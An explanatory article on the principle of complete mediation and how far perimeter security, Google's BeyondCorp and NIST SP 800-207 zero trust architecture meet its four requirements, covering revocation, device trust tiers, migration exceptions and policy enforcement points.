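# Zero trust architecture and the principle of complete mediation

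## What does complete mediation require, and how did corporate networks depart from it?

Complete mediation is the computer security principle that a system must check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder stated it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975, when a computer was usually one large machine that many people shared through terminals. Zero trust architecture is a much later approach to securing a whole enterprise. It grants no trust based on network location alone, and access depends on identity, the state of the device and policy. It is best known from BeyondCorp, which Google built for its own staff, and from Special Publication 800-207 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

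Between the 1975 principle and zero trust, companies mostly guarded the edge of their networks and let much of the traffic inside pass because of where it came from. Zero trust was meant to end that practice. It is harder to say whether it also restores complete mediation, because the principle requires more than a check at every entry point, and because some requests for internal data now come from AI agents, which read files and call services by themselves on behalf of a person or a team.

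### Subjects, resources and guards

Access control determines who may do what with which data. The subject is whoever or whatever requests access, which may be a person, a program, a device or some combination of them. A resource (called an "object" in the 1975 paper) is what the subject wants to use, such as a file, a record, an application or a service. A subject may have permission to read a file but not to change it. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an airline. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent can also print the full passenger list for his own flights. The airline may want to keep that list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it goes to a manager at the right level.

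Any such decision depends on two separate facts. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes authentication as answering the question "Who said this?" and authorization as answering "Who is trusted to access this?" A password shows that the person at the terminal is the boarding agent, but not whether boarding agents may print the list for tonight's flight, and a system can get either of these right and the other wrong. The reference monitor is a guard that examines each request for a resource and uses both answers to grant or refuse it.

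The guard needs a record of who may come in, and a designer can keep it with the resource or with the subject. An access control list stays with the resource and names the subjects that may use it, like the list of credit accounts a shop clerk checks for a customer's name. A capability is an unforgeable ticket that the subject holds and presents, like a key that opens a lock for anyone who has it. Capabilities are quick to verify, because the guard makes one comparison instead of searching a list. However, they are hard to take back, and it can be hard to tell who is accountable for their use.

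Saltzer and Schroeder observed that most real systems of the time used both lists and tickets. A guard at the top checked a list and only issued temporary tickets, which a faster guard underneath accepted. The token that a browser holds after a modern login is a ticket of this kind. This arrangement is efficient, but something has to keep the tickets in agreement with the list.

### The principle and its four requirements

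Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws. In the penetration exercises they mention, users of many different systems had always managed to write programs that reached data they had no right to. Part of the difficulty is that a secure system has to prevent *all* unauthorized use, and proving that it does would require showing that its designers had anticipated every possible threat.

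*Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (Saltzer, 1974) described the time-sharing system then running at MIT and listed five principles its builders had learned from working on it. One, a forerunner of complete mediation, was to check every access to every object for "current authority". The 1975 wording omitted "current" but still required the authority to be up to date, and that requirement causes most of the trouble.

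The six-sentence 1975 text opens with the rule, "Every access to every object must be checked for authority", and then explains what follows from it. The rule and its consequences together set four requirements.

1. Check every access to every object. A program that reads the same file twice should pass two checks. According to the textbook chapter *Design Principles* (2002), most systems would skip the second check and rely on the stored result of the first.
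2. Do so in every phase of operation, which for Saltzer and Schroeder includes initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. Backup is a good test, since a backup program has to read everybody's files. In Multics the processes that made backup copies and ran the printers were subject to access control lists just as ordinary users were. An owner who left the printer process off a file's list could be sure that nobody printed the file by accident.
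3. Identify the source of each request reliably. The word in the text is "foolproof". Multics did not run a job merely because a deck of punched cards carried somebody's name. An operator's process read the cards in and held them, and the job began only when a user who had logged in with a password requested it.
4. Update remembered results when authority changes. If the airline moves a boarding agent to baggage handling at noon, a terminal that looked up his permissions at nine must not still be printing passenger lists for him at one. Saltzer and Schroeder advise designers to be sceptical of any proposal to gain speed by remembering the result of a check. They stop short of forbidding it.

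They also don't treat any of the eight principles as an absolute rule. The principles "serve best as warnings", and a violation is a sign of possible trouble that the designer should either deal with or confirm is unimportant. So remembering results does not by itself make a system insecure, but its designers should explain how long a remembered result can be wrong and what somebody could do with it in the meantime.

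Complete mediation requires a system to check permissions at every request, but it doesn't require those permissions to be sensible. If the list for a salary file names all five thousand employees of a company, a server that checks the list at each request satisfies the principle, even though every employee can read the salaries. Keeping the list short is a matter of least privilege, another of the eight principles, under which every program and user should have only the permissions the job needs.

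Complete mediation also does not govern what happens to data after a legitimate release. Saltzer and Schroeder call that further level of protection "putting strings on information." Their example is a taxpayer who gives income figures to an adviser and does not want them to reach a firm that prepares mailing lists. Few computer systems in 1975 could enforce such a condition, and their mechanisms were incomplete.

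### Withdrawing access from someone who is using it

The requirement to update remembered results is harder to meet than it sounds, because it raises the question of what should happen to a person in the middle of his work. Early in the paper, Saltzer and Schroeder describe an owner who revokes a user's access to a file while the user has it open.

Suppose that Doe has let Smith edit a price list, and then notices that one page reveals an unannounced merger. If the system lets Smith finish editing, he may read or copy that page. If it cuts him off at once, it may leave the file with new prices in the first half and old ones in the second. Saltzer and Schroeder offer no general rule for choosing between the two, but they conclude that provisions for changing permissions matter at least as much as provisions for setting them initially.

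Under a strict reading of complete mediation, once Doe has changed the list to exclude Smith, any stored result that still admits him is out of date, and his next access must fail. But even the strictest system can only refuse later accesses and cannot take back what Smith has already read.

How quickly the next access fails depends on the mechanism that checks it. Much of the 1975 paper concerns the hardware of the time, particularly descriptors, which are values that hold or lead to the location of protected data. A running program could reach only the parts of memory for which the processor held descriptors, and hardware in the path to memory checked every reference against them. This check was fast enough to perform on every reference, but searching an access control list each time would have been too slow.

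To show why, Saltzer and Schroeder describe a teaching model in which each stored segment of data has an access controller containing the segment's location and its access control list. When a program tries to write to the segment, the processor first finds the controller and sends it the user's identifier, the kind of access requested and the position within the segment. The memory system then searches the list for that identifier. It forms the real address and carries out the write only if the identifier is listed with permission to write. These steps happen one after another, and several are themselves memory references, so the machine makes several memory references for each one the program needed.

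The model addresses this with a hidden "shadow" register. The first time a program uses a pointer to a segment, the processor goes through the whole procedure and copies the segment's location and the permissions into the shadow register. Later references through the same pointer use that copy. A program that reads ten thousand words from one segment then needs one list search and ten thousand quick comparisons, rather than ten thousand searches.

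The shadow register holds a remembered result, which is suspect under the principle of complete mediation. If Doe strikes Smith's name from the list, the permissions already in the shadow registers of running processors do not change, and Smith's program keeps working. Saltzer and Schroeder say complete revocability can be restored by clearing all the shadow registers of all the processors and restarting any list searches in progress, so that the next use of each pointer triggers a fresh check. Every program on the machine then has to repeat its searches, including programs that never used the file, even though Doe removed only one name from one list.

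Multics, a real machine, did better. *The Multics Virtual Memory* gives control of access "at each reference" as one of the system's two design goals for stored information. Multics derived each descriptor from an access control list and kept pointers from the list to all the descriptors made from it. Saltzer reports that any change to a list therefore reached every descriptor at once, with no need to disturb unrelated programs. This required the system to keep track of where every descriptor was at all times.

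Complete mediation was one reason the Multics designers shelved a feature they wanted. The feature would have let a file's owner attach a small program to an entry on the list to set extra conditions, such as allowing access only at certain hours or only after another user gave an OK. Running the program at every read or write would have added too much overhead. Running it only when the user first brought the file into use would have broken the rule that every reference be valid and made revocation difficult, especially on a machine that ran for long periods without stopping. Providing a safe place to run such a program also required a lot of extra machinery. Saltzer describes the decision to shelve the feature as temporary.

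UNIX, by contrast, checks a file's permissions only when a process opens it. The operating system then issues a file descriptor, which records the access allowed and which the process uses from then on. If the owner later withdraws permission, the operating system still allows the reads, which *Design Principles* cites as a plain violation of complete mediation. Many systems have tolerated this violation. It matters little when a file stays open for a second or two, but it is more serious when a program holds a file open for a month.

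Revoking access was hardest in pure capability systems. Once Smith holds a ticket, he can store copies anywhere and pass them to friends, and Doe cannot find them. Doe can only destroy the original segment, which also shuts out the people he still trusts. Saltzer and Schroeder describe Redell's solution, in which Doe creates an intermediate object for each person, and that person's ticket leads to the data through it. Doe can then shut out Smith by destroying Smith's intermediate object. Saltzer and Schroeder conclude that revocation requires indirection, meaning that every use of a permission must pass through a point the owner still controls.

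### Why one machine was easier than a network

A shared computer of the 1970s had such a point because one operating system controlled all the files, running programs and terminal lines, and no program could reach data except through it. Even so, Saltzer counted roughly 2,000 program modules in Multics, of which some 300 could in principle compromise protection. At an average of perhaps 200 lines each, those 300 modules held around 60,000 lines of code, and a single mistake in them could defeat the protection.

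A network removes the single point. Lampson and colleagues explain the difference in terms of the channel on which a request arrives, which may be a wire, a network connection or a call from another program. The guard has to work out from the channel who is responsible for the request. This is easy on one machine, since the operating system provides all the channels and records the user behind each process. In their example of the harder case, a user logs in to a workstation and runs an accounting application, which sends a request to a file server on another machine. That request involves the user, two machines, two operating systems, two pieces of application software and two channels, and the server may have reason to trust only some of these.

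A network address is weak evidence of who is making a request. Lampson and colleagues count it as a channel but remark that it is not very secure. The ident protocol, described in *Design Principles*, let one computer ask another for the name of the user behind a connection, but a hostile computer could reply with any name its owner liked.

Remembered results get worse too. The Multics method of tracking down every copy has a network equivalent, in which the source of a permission keeps a list of all the places that may have stored it and notifies each one of a change. Lampson and colleagues considered that method and chose another, partly because it fails whenever the source cannot reach the place where the copy is. (They gave stored results an expiry date instead.)

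The problem was also partly organisational, and no protocol could fix that part. A company's payroll system, document store and bug tracker usually came from different suppliers in different decades. Each typically had its own list of users, login page and definition of a permission, though some had none of these. When an employee left, an administrator might close his account in the central directory but forget the wiki, which kept its own list. In a company with two hundred internal applications, complete mediation would have required each one to identify the source of every request reliably and check the request against an up-to-date record, during maintenance as well as normal use.

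### The guarded edge

Most companies used a cheaper approach called perimeter security, which guarded the edge of the network and trusted what was inside it. As offices connected to the internet in the 1990s, companies placed a firewall between the internal network and the internet. A firewall is a device or program that checks each connection against a set of rules, typically based on its source address, destination address and type of service. A common set of rules let employees connect outwards, let the public reach the web and mail servers, and blocked all other incoming connections. Inside the firewall, a desktop computer could often reach nearly any file server, printer or database in the company.

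Virtual private networks (VPNs) let travelling employees connect to the corporate network. The employee logs in to a gateway at the network's edge, and software on the laptop sets up an encrypted connection to it. The laptop then receives an internal address. In a simple VPN, the laptop can reach whatever an office computer can reach until the connection ends.

This design was defensible. Saltzer and Schroeder had accepted that "contracts, ignorance, or barbed wire fences" might do some of the work of protection instead of the computer. They had also described a case in which location stands in for identity. If the supervisor program permanently ties one terminal to one user's virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own storage), the system needs no password, because a padlock can control who uses the terminal. A firewall with an internal network behind it works on similar reasoning.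 But the padlocked terminal gave access only to one user's files, over a line that went nowhere else, whereas an office network socket gave access to the whole company's files, and after the VPN so did a laptop in a hotel. Some security specialists objected early on to this reliance on the network's edge.

The firewall has fairly clear limits when measured against the four requirements. It checks only traffic that crosses the network's edge, so it plays no part when one internal machine accesses another. It identifies the source mostly by address. A place on the internal network also serves as an unusually permissive remembered result. One check at the firewall, or one decision to plug in a cable, stays in force for as long as the machine is connected and counts in favour of every request it makes.

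This allows lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from one compromised machine or account to others inside the same organisation. Typically, an employee opens an infected attachment, which runs the intruder's program on the employee's computer, with an internal address and the employee's permissions. The intruder then surveys the network and perhaps finds a shared folder open to any internal machine. A script in the folder contains the password of a service account. That account works on a server where an administrator has recently logged in, and the server's memory holds credentials that open the customer database. After the first step, the intruder never has to cross the firewall inwards. Saltzer and Schroeder described the underlying difficulty in 1975, writing that the biggest complication of a shared computer with remote access is that the intruder may be "an otherwise legitimate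 user".

Companies kept access control inside the network, but they began to treat location as a reason for trust. Operating systems still checked file permissions, databases had accounts, and payroll applications generally required a password from everybody, wherever they sat. In the bluntest cases, a service checked only whether a request came from an internal address. More often, an internal location was used to justify weaker protection, such as a login without a second factor, an unencrypted connection, or a security update postponed to the next quarter on the grounds that only employees could reach the machine. Because internal services were widely reachable, a flaw in any one of them was exposed to every computer in the building.

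Only some of the failures in the case above come from trust in location. The shared folder let the intruder in because of his address, but the customer database granted his request because he supplied valid credentials, and it would have done the same on a network with no perimeter. A system can check every access and still admit a thief if it identifies him as someone else, which is why the 1975 text also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. An intruder with a stolen password can get past that identification from anywhere on the network.

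## How does Google's BeyondCorp check a request?

BeyondCorp decides whether a Google employee may reach one of the company's internal applications. Google built it partly in response to Operation Aurora, an attack from China on its corporate infrastructure that it detected in mid-December 2009. According to Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), which made the attack public a month later, the intruders had stolen intellectual property and had also targeted at least twenty other large companies.

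That announcement did not describe how the intruders moved around inside the network, but Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, later outlined this in a speech. He said that Google had built high walls and that attackers who got past them "had wide internal access". He presented BeyondCorp as part of the response, and eWeek's *Google Outlines Best Practices for Zero-Trust Data Access Controls* dates the start of the work to 2010.

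*How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) lists Google's other, more ordinary reasons for adopting it. Employees were working from homes and hotels, and a VPN was awkward on a phone. Some contractors worked in Google's offices, on the internal network, but needed only a few of its applications. Other applications had moved to outside cloud providers.

Ward and Beyer (2014) published the first description of the design in *BeyondCorp*. They advise companies to assume that an internal network is as dangerous as the public internet and to build applications accordingly. Google applied this assumption by moving its internal applications onto the internet.

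Google changed its office network to fit BeyondCorp. When a laptop in a Google building joins the network, it presents a certificate, and a server assigns it to what Ward and Beyer call the unprivileged network. The laptop can then reach the internet, a few basic services such as name lookup, and the systems that manage its software, but it generally can't reach the application servers directly. The server assigns a machine without a valid certificate to a guest or repair network. An engineer at her desk therefore takes the same path to an application as an engineer in an airport, and the main difference is a little delay.

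BeyondCorp can still consider a user's location, but location alone is no longer enough to gain access. The rules can take location into account where an application needs it, and a login from an unfamiliar place may change how much the system trusts the user.

### One request, step by step

Ward and Beyer illustrate the design with codereview.corp.google.com, the site where Google's engineers read, discuss and submit source code. Anyone on the public internet can look up this name, which points to an access proxy, a server that checks requests on their way to internal applications.

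Suppose an engineer opens the site from an airport. Her laptop first presents its device certificate, a credential specific to that machine. This identifies the laptop but not the person, so the proxy redirects her browser to the single sign-on system, a login page that many applications share. She enters her password and a second factor. The system checks her against Google's databases of users and groups and issues a token, a short-lived credential that shows she has logged in. Her browser then returns to the proxy with the token.

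A component called the Access Control Engine now applies the rule for this site. It confirms four things:

- She belongs to the engineering group.
- Her own trust level is high enough.
- The laptop is a managed device in good standing, meaning one that Google procured and administers.
- The laptop's trust level is high enough.

If all four conditions hold, the proxy passes the request to a server that runs the code review application. Otherwise, it refuses the request. When she clicks on another file a minute later, she does not have to log in again, but the engine repeats all four checks.

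The token is a ticket in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, but it proves only who she is. The engine grants permission based on the rule and the records behind it, which it looks up for every request. If her manager moves her out of engineering at noon, her token may still be valid at one o'clock, but the first check fails as soon as the new group list has reached the engine.

*BeyondCorp 5* (Escobedo, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) reports that the proxy serves about 12 million "access denied" pages a day for web traffic alone. This figure includes refusals to employees with out-of-date laptops as well as to intruders, so it does not measure attacks. An experienced engineer could need several minutes to find the cause of a refusal, and there were so many refusals that Google built a portal to explain them automatically.

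Cittadini, Spear and colleagues (2016) report in *BeyondCorp Part III* that Google decided against building these checks into every application because it would have slowed the launch of new products. With a shared proxy, an application's owner writes a short configuration and gets the device check, login and logging. This largely solves the problem of a company with two hundred applications that each define permissions differently, at least for deciding who may enter each one.

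A shared proxy protects an application only if requests cannot bypass the proxy. The proxy and the application server authenticate each other over an encrypted channel, so the server can verify that a request has passed the proxy's checks. The proxy also removes the user's credential before it forwards the request. Otherwise, a compromised application could use the credential to access other applications through the proxy as that user.

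### How reliable the identification is

BeyondCorp's biggest improvement over the firewall is in the third requirement, reliable identification. A thief with a stolen password also needs the second factor and a managed device. Cittadini and colleagues say that nobody can copy the device certificate's private key to another machine if the laptop keeps it in secure hardware. If a certificate appears on a second machine, the inventory system detects that the other details don't match and lowers the trust level of the devices involved.

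The 2016 design used weaker identification for phones. Instead of a certificate, the proxy relied on an identifier that the phone's operating system or management software supplied. The proxy can also switch off user authentication for requests that don't come from a user, such as a software management system's request for the latest security updates.

*Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) describes an exception for some older applications that could not present a certificate. Google temporarily let their traffic through if it came from the unprivileged network, reasoning that a device must have shown a certificate to join that network. This may well have been a sensible stopgap, but it again used network location in place of identity.

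An intruder who takes over the employee's own laptop is harder to stop. He can use the key without copying it, along with the token in the browser, and his requests pass all four checks as long as the laptop's record looks healthy.

An intruder who controls an employee's laptop can't move from it to an open shared folder or a half-forgotten server, as he could on a perimeter network, because the laptop has no direct route to them. But he can still open whatever that employee is allowed to open. King, Janosko and colleagues (2018) acknowledge this in *BeyondCorp*, writing that "the platforms that make up the fleet are the new perimeter." They also advise companies to assume that some machines will be compromised, and to have each machine send its logs to a central store before an intruder can stop it from doing so.

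### Trust worked out in advance

Two of the four checks concern the laptop, so the decision depends on how accurate Google's device inventory, its record of its machines, is. Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues (2016) report in *BeyondCorp* that the inventory drew on over 15 data sources and took in about three million changes a day. Software collects some of the data automatically, such as the operating system version or the result of the last security scan. People enter the rest, such as the name of a machine's owner.

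The data sources identify machines in different ways. The purchasing records may list a laptop by its serial number, the disk encryption system by the serial number of its hard drive, and the certificate authority by the fingerprint of its certificate. Software has to work out that these identifiers belong to the same laptop, which is harder when technicians swap parts between machines during repairs. Osborn and colleagues mention single records that turn out to contain data about two devices. The trust level in such a record may be wrong for both, and the check at the proxy will still apply it.

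A program called the Trust Inferer uses the merged record to assign each device to a trust tier. A high tier might require an encrypted disk, working management software, the latest security patches and consistent data from every source. Each application has a minimum tier. A laptop that lacks a few minor patches may drop to a middle tier and lose access to some business applications. One that lacks a critical patch may be limited to the services that repair it, and Google can block a stolen laptop from all applications and services.

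Google gives more trusted devices shorter-lived credentials. These devices can reach more sensitive data, so Google checks more often that the user is present. The more frequent checks give employees a reason not to ask for a higher trust tier than their work needs.

The Trust Inferer works out the tier before anyone makes a request, so at the moment of access the engine compares two tiers instead of consulting dozens of fields from 15 sources. Precomputation also gives every entry point the same data and lets Google act against a machine that is switched off. Osborn and colleagues give the example of Stagefright, a flaw in Android phones. Google denied access to possibly vulnerable devices before they requested it.

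But a precomputed tier is a remembered result, like the contents of the shadow register in the 1975 model. Unlike that model, BeyondCorp sends changes to the places that use the copy, and Osborn and colleagues say a change typically takes effect in less than a second. They were more concerned that some facts, such as whether the user has just supplied a second factor, cannot be worked out in advance, so the engine has to examine them at the time of the request.

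The one-second figure does not apply to every change. Google's own tools can publish each change as it happens, but the system has to poll some outside products at intervals, so their changes may take several minutes to register. The delay is also measured only from when a source records the change. If a thief takes a laptop on Friday evening and the owner reports it on Monday, the record may be wrong all weekend. Google tries to shorten this gap by refusing to replace a lost laptop until its user has reported the loss.

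King and colleagues describe a deliberate grace period for non-critical patches, during which an out-of-date laptop keeps its access. BeyondCorp still checks the laptop against its policy, which permits access during this period. In serious cases, the team that responds to attacks can remove a machine's trust directly.

Google applies the same idea to certificates. The usual way to cancel a certificate is to publish it on a revocation list, which every server must consult. Cittadini and colleagues lower the device's tier in the inventory instead and ignore such lists. The certificate stays valid, but the device's record no longer grants any access. This is close to the indirection that Redell proposed for capabilities. It also protects Google if somebody steals the key that signs the certificates, because a forged certificate has no trusted entry in the inventory.

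### The order of the rules

The engine has two kinds of rules. Global rules apply to every application, such as a rule that bars devices in a low tier from submitting source code. Other rules apply to a single service and usually concern the user, such as a rule that admits a certain group of vendors to one web application. The engine uses the first rule that matches a request, as a traditional firewall does.

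The order of the rules therefore matters. If an early rule admits all employees to a site, a stricter rule for the same site further down never takes effect. Cittadini and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen, but say that Google's security team finds the scheme fairly easy to reason about. Application owners write many of the rules themselves, and some of their mistakes get past the tests, so engineers also need a quick way to undo a change.

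An early global rule lets Google respond quickly in an emergency. When Google learned of an unpatched flaw in plugins that came with its Chrome browser, the security team wrote a high-priority rule that sent anyone with an outdated version to a page of update instructions. Google enforced it across the company within 30 minutes. If each application had its own checks, the team would have had to persuade every application's owner to make the same change.

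When an employee is dismissed, the revocation process adds them to a special group, and an existing rule near the top denies that group access to everything. So for web requests, BeyondCorp comes close to meeting the fourth requirement, that a system update remembered results when authority changes. It still keeps stored copies in places, though, and Escobedo and colleagues mention that their troubleshooting portal deliberately skips several layers of them so that users see fresh information.

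### New machines, outages and repairs

The second requirement, to check in every phase of operation, is hard to meet when Google issues a new laptop. The laptop needs software from Google's internal store before it can qualify as trusted, but the store is a sensitive system that only trusted devices should reach. King and colleagues solved this with an intermediate level called "Identified", for machines that the inventory lists in good standing but that do not yet qualify as trusted. These machines can reach the part of the store they need to repair themselves, but nothing more sensitive.

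If the proxy stopped working every time a data source failed, thousands of people could lose their tools, so Google takes periodic snapshots of all the data and keeps them locally. The proxy can then keep checking requests during an outage, but with old data. A laptop reported stolen during the outage may still look trustworthy in the snapshot. Cittadini and colleagues do not give a maximum age for a snapshot, so it's hard to say how much this matters.

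Recovery from a larger failure depends on a very small group of maintainers. They can replay a log of inventory changes to restore an earlier known good state, and they can push special changes to the access policy to let themselves back in. Google also had to design ways to repair the proxy that do not depend on the proxy, because a failure would otherwise lock out the people who need to fix it. But these recovery paths bypass the checks that apply to everyone else. Restoring an earlier state could also bring back trust that Google had since withdrawn, unless somebody reapplies the later changes.

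BeyondCorp addresses this second requirement for startup, but only partly for failure. Its designers clearly considered both, which a firewall at the edge of the network does not require.

### Where the checks become coarser

Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, and the proxy's check on each request does only part of this. When an engineer opens a change to the source code, the proxy checks whether she may use the code review site from her laptop. The application must then decide whether she may approve that particular change.

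The proxy can distinguish between some actions within an application. Ward and Beyer say it might require less of someone viewing an entry in the bug tracker than of someone updating it. This works when the two actions have different web addresses, but less well when the difference is in the body of the request, which the proxy did not examine for this purpose.

Cittadini and colleagues chose this division deliberately. The proxy enforces broad company policy, while rules such as "user A is authorized to modify resource B" are left to the application, which has the information about its own resources. The proxy can pass along the device's trust level so that the application can show less detail on a less trusted machine. They report little duplication between the two layers, because company-wide rules and application rules mostly cover different things.

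The arrangement is reasonable, but under it BeyondCorp alone cannot guarantee the first requirement. The two layers together may satisfy it if the code review application checks each change against an up-to-date list. If an application checks nothing after the proxy lets a user in, everyone who gets in can read everything there. Valente and Zalewski (2026) make the same judgement from inside Google in *Beyond Zero*, which places BeyondCorp's trust boundary at the application or tool.

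For some kinds of traffic, the proxy checks only the request that starts a session. Remote desktop software, which lets an employee see and control a distant computer, becomes unpleasant to use if every mouse movement has to travel through a proxy. The proxy therefore checks the user and the device against its rules when the session begins. The two computers then receive a shared secret, and the session runs without passing through the proxy.

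Google uses encrypted tunnels for older programs that do not use HTTP or that expect a direct connection to their server. The proxy authorizes the user and the device when the connection starts. Data then flows between the device and an encryption server, which limits traffic to the services and ports the program needs but does not recheck the user and the device each time the program requests a file.

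UNIX makes the same compromise with open files. If an engineer starts a remote session at nine and her laptop drops to a lower tier at ten, her next web request is checked against the new tier, but the remote session is not checked again. Google can move an untrustworthy machine in an office to a quarantine network, which limits what it can reach. Cittadini and colleagues describe no equivalent for a session from a hotel. How long such an approval can safely last is a problem for many systems besides Google's.

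### Moving a company behind the proxy

This applies only to traffic that goes through the checks, and at first almost none did. People did their daily work on Google's old network, so the company could not switch it off at once, and the migration took years. For much of that time, whether Google checked a request depended on which network the device was on.

Each application went through three stages. In the first, employees reached it directly from the old privileged network, or by VPN from outside. In the second, outside users went through the proxy while those on the privileged network still connected directly, so the same engineer could go through the full set of checks at home but bypass the proxy in the office. In the third, everybody went through the proxy.

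Peck and colleagues considered blocking applications one at a time on the old network, but rejected this as hard to coordinate and too likely to interrupt people's work. Instead they built the unprivileged network in its final form and moved each device onto it once that device was ready.

To find out which devices were ready for the new network, Google sampled traffic from its network equipment and installed a program on employees' machines that simulated the new network's restrictions. The program had a logging mode, which recorded traffic that the new network would have blocked but let it through, and an enforcement mode, which blocked it.

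According to Ward and Beyer, Google first looked for users and devices with more than 99.9% eligible traffic, meaning traffic that would not have failed, over 30 consecutive days. It turned on enforcement for those with more than 99.99%. Users who ran into trouble could switch back to logging mode. After 30 successful days under enforcement, a device became a strong candidate for the unprivileged network and could move there the next time it connected.

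These numbers show how little the change would disturb people, but they don't measure how well the new checks worked. A laptop that sent all its traffic to web applications would pass easily, even if its owner had far more access to those applications than he needed. The tiny remainder could also be important, because a payment system that somebody uses once a month accounts for very little of 30 days of traffic.

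The method worked well for moving many people without stopping their work. Peck and colleagues report that over half of Google's devices had moved within a year of the start of automatic migration. The analysis also revealed unexpected traffic and services that Google had supposedly shut down but that were still running for no clear purpose. Google later made the unprivileged network the default for every device, one site at a time, with exceptions for jobs that still depended on unsuitable applications.

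Google reduced VPN access at the same time. If an employee used the VPN for 45 days without reaching anything that required it, the system sent a warning, then withdrew their access 30 days later unless their usage changed.

### The exceptions that stayed

Some applications were much harder to move. *BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust* (Gonçalves, O'Malley and colleagues, 2023) describes applications that could not present a certificate, used non-web protocols, or recognised their users only by network address. Some of these had many users even though Google did not officially support them. They had worked by accident, because the old network let almost anything through. Permission that a program can use merely because of where or for whom it runs is called ambient authority, and Gonçalves and colleagues warn that people and systems come to depend on it wherever it exists.

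Google let users of such applications stay on the privileged network as exceptions. It had too many employees to approve each case by hand, so full-time staff could grant themselves an exception by choosing from a list of known problem cases. Temporary workers asked through their managers.

The exceptions lasted longer than planned. After the first successes, management support waned and work on the difficult cases ran short of money. Google switched off the analysis that had been finding these cases. The number of people with exceptions then grew, in groups of a few dozen to several thousand, and the BeyondCorp team understood less and less about what they needed.

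Osborn and colleagues wrote in 2016 that software enforced an owner and an expiry date for every exception granted to a service. Gonçalves and colleagues later listed expiry and renewal among the lessons they learned, which suggests that this enforcement did not cover all the exceptions for users and networks. King and colleagues had rightly concluded in 2018 that if an exception never expires, the control is not working and needs a new design.

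Google also made openings in the new network itself. These let any corporate device connect directly to printers, let engineers use SSH (a way to control another computer by typed commands) across corporate networks, and kept access open to the chat servers that engineers use in emergencies. The openings applied regardless of who was using them, so for that traffic Google had gone back to the old rule that being on the network was enough to get access. They lasted much longer than anyone had planned.

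Google eventually closed them. Printing moved to an outside cloud service that works over the web. SSH users moved to a dedicated proxy, and Google put the chat servers behind the BeyondCorp proxy, taking care that they would still work in a disaster. For other programs that were hard to move, it built a more selective VPN, which connects each user only to a fixed set of servers and follows BeyondCorp's access decisions.

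Google also kept the ordinary VPN, this time as a compromise. When the COVID-19 pandemic closed the offices in 2020, people who depended on the privileged network lost access to it, because it was available only in the offices. Many of their support teams turned to the VPN, and Google then removed these users' access to the privileged network on the condition that they keep using the VPN in the office too.

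Gonçalves and colleagues say that this does not remove trust based on the network, but they count it as progress because each permitted flow of traffic now has a known owner and new programs can no longer come to depend on the old network unnoticed. In 2023 Google was still moving the remaining VPN users to better solutions. Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *Going Beyond Zero*, call the company's internal adoption of BeyondCorp a success but do not say how many exceptions remain.

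## What does NIST SP 800-207 require to be checked?

Google built BeyondCorp around its own inventory and applications, so another organisation can't simply copy it. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) describes the approach in general terms, without depending on any product. NIST published it in August 2020 as Special Publication 800-207, for people who design security for large organisations, above all US federal agencies.

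NIST SP 800-207 defines zero trust as a collection of ideas for deciding each access request accurately, and with the least privilege necessary, on a network that the organisation regards as compromised. A zero trust architecture is an organisation's plan for applying those ideas. The goal is to "minimize uncertainty" in the decisions, because Rose and colleagues think it cannot be eliminated.

"Require" is slightly too strong a word for SP 800-207. Rose and colleagues call their seven tenets "the ideal goal" and accept that an organisation may not implement all of them in pure form. NIST's *Architecture and Builds*, part of a later practical guide, describes zero trust as a set of principles and "not a set of technical specifications that can be complied with". SP 800-207 still has influence, though. GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026), a review by the US Congress's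 audit office, judged 22 federal agencies' plans partly by NIST's migration steps.

### The seven tenets

In plain words, the tenets are:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource. An organisation may also count employees' own devices if they can reach its systems.
2. The organisation secures all communication, wherever it comes from. A request from inside the office must meet the same requirements as one from outside.
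3. The organisation grants access to one resource for one session, after evaluating the requester, and with only the privileges the task needs. Approval for one resource does not carry over to another.
4. A dynamic policy determines access. It considers the identity of the user, the application and the state of the device, and possibly also behaviour, time and location.
5. The organisation monitors the condition of all its devices and software. It may treat a device with known flaws differently from a healthy one, or refuse it altogether.
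6. The organisation authenticates and authorizes strictly before it allows access, and keeps reassessing trust while the access lasts.
7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its devices, traffic and access requests, and uses it to improve its policies.

The tenets cover employees and partner organisations, but not anonymous visitors to a public website, because an organisation has no control over their devices.

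The tenets of NIST SP 800-207 require more than complete mediation in one respect, because the third tenet includes least privilege. Their requirements for how often to check access are harder to compare with the 1975 text.

### One request to a personnel database

NIST SP 800-207 divides access control among three components. The policy engine decides whether to grant access. The policy administrator carries out the decision by opening or closing the path to the resource. The policy enforcement point sits in that path and allows or blocks traffic. The engine and the administrator together form the policy decision point, and some products combine them in a single service.

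Suppose an employee in human resources wants to open the personnel database from her company laptop. Software on the laptop, which NIST calls a device agent, intercepts the request and forwards it to the administrator, which passes it to the engine. The engine decides whether to grant access based on the information it has about her, the laptop and the database, and logs the decision.

If the answer is yes, the administrator sets up a channel between the laptop and a gateway directly in front of the database, and may send both ends an address and a session key. The laptop and the gateway then connect and start exchanging encrypted data. The administrator closes the connection when she finishes, when the session times out, or when she fails to log in again on request.

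The device agent and the gateway together form the enforcement point. The database communicates only with its gateway, so an intruder elsewhere in the building can't reach it directly. The components exchange instructions on a logically separate network, called the control plane, which ordinary machines can't access. An intruder on the network that carries the data therefore can't directly send the gateway false instructions.

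In this account, the engine decides once, and everything she does in the database afterwards goes through the open channel. This is more like Google's tunnels for older programs, or an open file in UNIX, than BeyondCorp's checks on web requests.

### Behind the enforcement point

Rose and colleagues call the area beyond each enforcement point an implicit trust zone, where everyone is trusted at least to the level of the last check. They compare it to the gate area of an airport, where passengers who have passed through the security checkpoint mill about with staff and crew, and everyone there is treated as screened.

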